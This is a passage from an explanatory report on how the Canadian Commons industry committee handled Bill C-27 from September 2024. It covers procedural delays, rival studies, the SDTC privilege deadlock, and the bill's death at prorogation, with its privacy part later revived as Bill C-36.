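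Turnbull denied there had been a filibuster. He said that he, the Conservatives and the other members had been asking officials for clarity, and had disagreed and debated vigorously. This is a fair description of May 22, when Williams alone used about half an hour and Turnbull's questions brought out the damage to the right to sue. It is much less convincing for May 29. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Masse did not care whether members called it a filibuster or extensive questioning, but said it was true that "the government side has been delaying".

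Garon saw filibusters on both sides, and events in September supported his view. When INDU first returned to the subamendment after the summer, Rempel Garner immediately moved a motion on another subject, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #134 for Industry, Science and Technology*. On September 26, the committee spent about five minutes on CPC-9, between two Conservative motions on other subjects. Garon called the second motion, on electric vehicles, in many ways a filibuster against Bill C-27, and complained that members had sent the officials home without using them. Masse was also reluctant to continue with CPC-9 that morning, because members had agreed earlier in the week to let the government return with a new position.

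Champagne's version was too broad in a different way, because he blamed all three opposition parties. Masse had said openly in May how he would vote on the tribunal, and Champagne's own party then kept talking.

Turnbull tried to adjourn the debate on Perkins's motion and lost 6 to 5. Garon voted against adjourning because he expected the same argument to resume at the next meeting. He suggested dropping the motion and sending Champagne a letter instead, and Perkins withdrew it with everyone's consent. The committee's minutes record an agreement that Lightbound, himself a Liberal, would write to the minister, refer to the La Presse article and urge him "to be more cautious" when speaking publicly about the committee's work.

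## Other studies, a blocked House and the end of the bill, September 2024 onwards

INDU met on Bill C-27 three times in September 2024 but spent nearly all of that time on other subjects. On September 23 the parties agreed to put the bill aside for four weeks while the government looked for a way around the tribunal dispute. INDU did not return to the bill after September 26.

### Competing motions in September

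In a motion on September 19, Michelle Rempel Garner requested two meetings on Futurpreneur, a non-profit organization that lends federal money to young entrepreneurs. She cited a news report of $45.9 million in write-offs and a possible conflict of interest over a loan to the husband of Mélanie Joly, the foreign minister. Ryan Turnbull replied that $45.9 million was the value of all the organization's loans, and that Joly's husband had repaid a loan made in 2013, before she was in government. Jean-Denis Garon suspected that the Conservatives wanted to delay the committee's work. INDU never conducted the study.

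According to openparliament.ca, Brian Masse opposed it for a different reason. He had proposed his own study of credit card costs that Monday and did not want another subject to go first. He told members that he had been fighting the card companies for two decades and needed a committee's help. INDU adopted his motion the same day, with support from all sides. It took far more time from Bill C-27 than any Conservative motion did.

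On September 23 Rick Perkins moved to obtain the industry department's contribution agreements with SDTC, the foundation facing conflict-of-interest allegations. The agreements set out how SDTC could spend public money. Debate ran to the end of that day's meeting. On September 26, after Garon had amended the motion to keep company names out of the documents, he and Masse voted with the Conservatives to pass it 6 to 5. Turnbull did not object to members reading the agreements but thought the Conservatives wanted to study SDTC "for evermore". Since the motion was only for documents, it took up no later meetings.

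Perkins's next motion would have taken four. He proposed a study of federal subsidies for electric-vehicle and battery plants, starting in the first week of November, when INDU was supposed to return to Bill C-27. Rempel Garner offered to move the start to January, or to the end of the credit card study if that came sooner. After more than an hour of debate, the other parties defeated her amendment and then the motion, both by 7 votes to 4. Garon accused the Conservatives of blocking everything, and guessed that they were doing so because they expected to be in government soon. The motion used up most of a meeting that INDU had reserved for the bill.

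### The agreement of September 23

The reservation was part of a schedule that Turnbull had proposed at the start of the September 23 meeting. INDU would spend that day and September 26 on Bill C-27, hear from François-Philippe Champagne by October 10, and otherwise spend the weeks of September 30 and October 7 studying credit cards. It would return to the bill on October 21 and continue, "uninterrupted by any other study", until it finished clause-by-clause consideration.

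Turnbull said the government would use the break to negotiate with the other parties. His first draft had also asked members to skip CPC-9 for now and continue with the bill. He dropped that idea when he found that the committee's procedure would have required them to set aside the whole of clause 2, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #135 for Industry, Science and Technology*.

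Masse supported the pause because he preferred "a proper plan coming back" to working out a compromise with officials during meetings. Garon called the proposal a sign of openness. Perkins asked to add "unless otherwise determined by the committee" to the promise of uninterrupted work. Turnbull accepted the addition, although he thought it redundant because a committee can always change its own schedule. The motion passed unanimously.

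The schedule, however, left only October 7 and 10 for the credit card study, because INDU did not sit on September 30, a holiday, and Champagne appeared on October 3. Masse's motion called for at least four meetings, so even holding the minimum would have meant delaying the bill past October 21 or interrupting the study halfway through.

### What INDU did instead

They delayed the bill. On October 21 Perkins, as vice-chair, opened the meeting while Joël Lightbound was on his way, and the transcript of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology shows that members went on with credit cards. The remaining meetings of 2024 were as follows:

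| Date | Business |
|---|---|
| October 3 | Champagne's mandate |
| October 7 to November 7, eight meetings | Credit cards |
| November 21 | Planning of future work |
| November 25 | Credit cards and payments, under an order of the House |
| November 28 and December 2 | Telephone and internet companies' contracts |
| December 5 | Payments, then telecom contracts |
| December 9 | Spending estimates, then payments |
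| December 12 | Payments |

None of these 16 meetings dealt with a clause of Bill C-27. Their minutes record only one decision about the bill. On October 7, before hearing the first witnesses on credit cards, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology approved another $7,000 for its study of the bill.

By October 24 INDU had held the four credit card meetings that Masse's motion required, and by November 7 it had held four more. Members of several parties kept adding subjects. On October 28 INDU agreed to Masse's motion to invite the head of Rogers, a telephone and internet company, over reports that it was raising prices during fixed contracts. On November 25 Vance Badawey, a Liberal, got unanimous consent to also invite the heads of Rogers's rivals Bell and Telus. The telecom study then took two full meetings and part of a third.

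### An order from the House

The credit card study also produced a short report that came back to the committee as a much larger task. On October 31, Rempel Garner moved that INDU encourage the federal Competition Bureau to look into possible anti-competitive behaviour in e-transfers, which people use to send money between bank accounts. Her motion also required INDU to report its concerns to the House. Turnbull tried to remove the reporting requirement but lost 6 to 5, and members then adopted the motion.

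The resulting report, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Potential anti-competitive behaviour in Canada’s e-Transfer ecosystem*, was one paragraph long. But once a committee has reported, any member can ask the House to debate and adopt the report. Rempel Garner did so on November 7, according to openparliament.ca (2024). Another member moved an amendment to send the report back to INDU with conditions for further study, and the House ordered this the same day. The report would not have existed if Turnbull had won his vote a week earlier.

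Lightbound told members on November 21 that the order named witnesses they had to invite and set a deadline of December 17. To meet it, he planned four-hour meetings on the next two Mondays. The committee heard from the Competition Bureau, the payment network Interac and, at its last meeting of the year, Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe.

From November 7, a House order gave INDU an obligation that it could not simply postpone in favour of Bill C-27. The order does not explain the missed return on October 21, more than two weeks earlier, and it did not require the meetings on telecom contracts.

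### The blocked House

The House of Commons was largely stuck that autumn over a different set of SDTC documents from those INDU had requested. On June 10, 2024, the House had ordered the government, the foundation and the auditor general to give their records on SDTC to its law clerk, who was to pass them to the federal police. The government withheld some material and blacked out other parts, arguing that Parliament should not be gathering evidence for the police.

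The Conservatives raised a question of privilege, a claim that someone has breached the rights of the House. On September 26 Speaker Greg Fergus ruled that the government appeared not to have complied with the order. His ruling gave the matter priority over nearly all government business until the House voted on what to do. The Conservatives moved to send the question to the House's procedure committee, as Fergus had suggested, but kept debating their own motion for the rest of the autumn. They said they would stop when the government handed over the documents in full.

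Chrystia Freeland, the finance minister, told INDU on December 9 that "a Conservative filibuster has blocked the work of our Parliament". Perkins replied that the only filibuster was her unwillingness to produce the documents. Each left out their own side's part in the deadlock. The government could have complied with the order, and the Conservatives could have let the House vote on a referral that the Liberals were willing to support.

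Committees could still meet during the blockage. INDU sat 16 times between October and December and could have used any free meeting for Bill C-27. But after committee, a bill returns to the House for report stage, where members can propose more amendments, and then for third reading, the final debate and vote. It then has to pass the Senate. Bill C-27 would have returned to the House as government business, so it would have had to wait behind the privilege debate.

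The government could still pass a bill with another party's help. In late November the New Democrats agreed to interrupt the privilege debate so that the House could approve a temporary sales-tax break. The House might have done the same for a compromise on privacy, but the government would have had to reach one first. The blockage in the House may also have made INDU's members less eager to return to Bill C-27, although those who explained the delay on November 21 gave a different reason.

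### The missing amendments

Turnbull opened that meeting by proposing a study of carbon pricing for industry. Masse said he was open to it, then asked, "where the hell are the amendments from the government on Bill C-27?" He said Champagne had promised the amendments in public and in private, and that members could not plan their work without knowing whether the government had given up on the bill.

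According to the transcript of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, Perkins said that when the House returned in September, Champagne had asked each party what it would take to get the bill through. The three opposition parties had told him, and he had promised to come back with changes to both the tribunal and the AI part. Perkins said Champagne had not done so, and complained that he was telling the media that the committee was blocking everything.

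Masse thought INDU had been waiting for perhaps four months. In fact the parties had agreed to the pause two months earlier, though nearly six months had passed since the last long debate on CPC-9. His complaint was otherwise well founded, because the government had proposed the break to negotiate, the date for resuming had passed a month before, and Turnbull did not produce a text or say when one would come.

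Turnbull did speak up for the bill later in the meeting, when Perkins proposed two meetings on a $2.1-billion federal loan to Telesat, a satellite company. Bernard Généreux, another Conservative, moved to hold them right after the study the House had ordered. Turnbull objected that he wanted to return to Bill C-27 then, and said the government had been "working very diligently to come up with options". Généreux replied that two meetings would make little difference, and that members could not even plan to work on the bill until Champagne answered them. Masse said he would not wait for "this unicorn to pop up". Généreux's change passed 6 to 5, which put Telesat ahead of the bill in the new year.

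The government's own position was inconsistent, because Turnbull had just used the first hour of the meeting to secure the carbon pricing study, which also called for at least two meetings. His motion set no date, so it did not formally displace the bill, but Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay of the Bloc objected to fitting another study into the work on Bill C-27.

The opposition could have acted without the government's amendments. CPC-9 was still before the committee, and the three parties could have pressed to resume work on it and pass it if the Bloc voted with the others. Their choice to wait was understandable, because the Liberals could have gone back to questioning officials, as they had on May 29, and Masse and Garon had both said they wanted an agreed solution.

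On December 9, Savard-Tremblay reminded Champagne that INDU had set the bill aside for three months so that he could propose a way around the tribunal, and asked when he would do it. Champagne said that nobody wanted progress more than he did. He said he had spoken to the Bloc's leader and that the government was willing to look at the tribunal to move the bill forward, but that this would "take a commitment from all parties". When pressed for a date, he answered "very soon", according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology.

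His answer was the clearest sign in the committee's record that the government might give up the tribunal, but he gave it three days before INDU's last meeting of the year and still had no text to offer. His request for support from the Conservatives and New Democrats was a poor reason for delay, because both parties had told INDU months earlier that they opposed the tribunal.

### What was left of the AI part

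By then AIDA's chances were poor. INDU was still on clause 2, and AIDA was in clause 39. Masse had told the committee on September 26 that he was not sure members could "legitimately get to the AI stuff". He said there was probably not enough time to get that part through the Senate as well, even if the Parliament lasted its full term. He wanted to save the work on privacy, which he thought would be useful to whichever party governed next.

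One way to do that was to split the bill and pass it in pieces, which Garon said on September 19 the Bloc had always wanted. He was most concerned about the privacy part, because Quebec had already passed its own privacy law and some other provinces were waiting for Ottawa before changing theirs. In November Masse said he had legislation ready to split the bill in the House and had discussed it with the other parties.

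A split would have removed the need to finish AIDA before sending the privacy law to the Senate. It would not have settled the dispute over the tribunal, which was in the privacy half of the bill, and the House would have had to find time for the split during the privilege debate or agree to it unanimously. AIDA itself would probably have stalled, since the New Democrats and the Bloc were mainly trying to save the privacy law.

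Champagne continued to defend the two parts together. On December 9 he told INDU that Canada needed to make progress at home to remain a leader on responsible AI. With no law in place, he pointed to a voluntary code of conduct that more than 30 companies had joined and to the new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, which would test AI models, but neither gave the government AIDA's enforcement powers.

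### Prorogation and after

On January 6, 2025, Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister once the Liberals chose a new leader. At his request, the governor general prorogued Parliament the same day. Bill C-27 died in committee, with CPC-9 and Perkins's subamendment still undecided. INDU had never voted on AIDA or on any of the AI amendments that Champagne sent in November 2023.

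The House can agree to restore a bill in a new session of the same Parliament, but it had no chance to do so because Mark Carney, Trudeau's successor, called an election in March before members returned.

Carney's government won the election and appointed a dedicated AI minister, Evan Solomon. In June 2025 Solomon said that he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on helping the industry grow, and that the government would not bring AIDA back in its old form. Bill C-36, introduced in June 2026, takes up the privacy part of Bill C-27 separately and would give enforcement to a new regulator.
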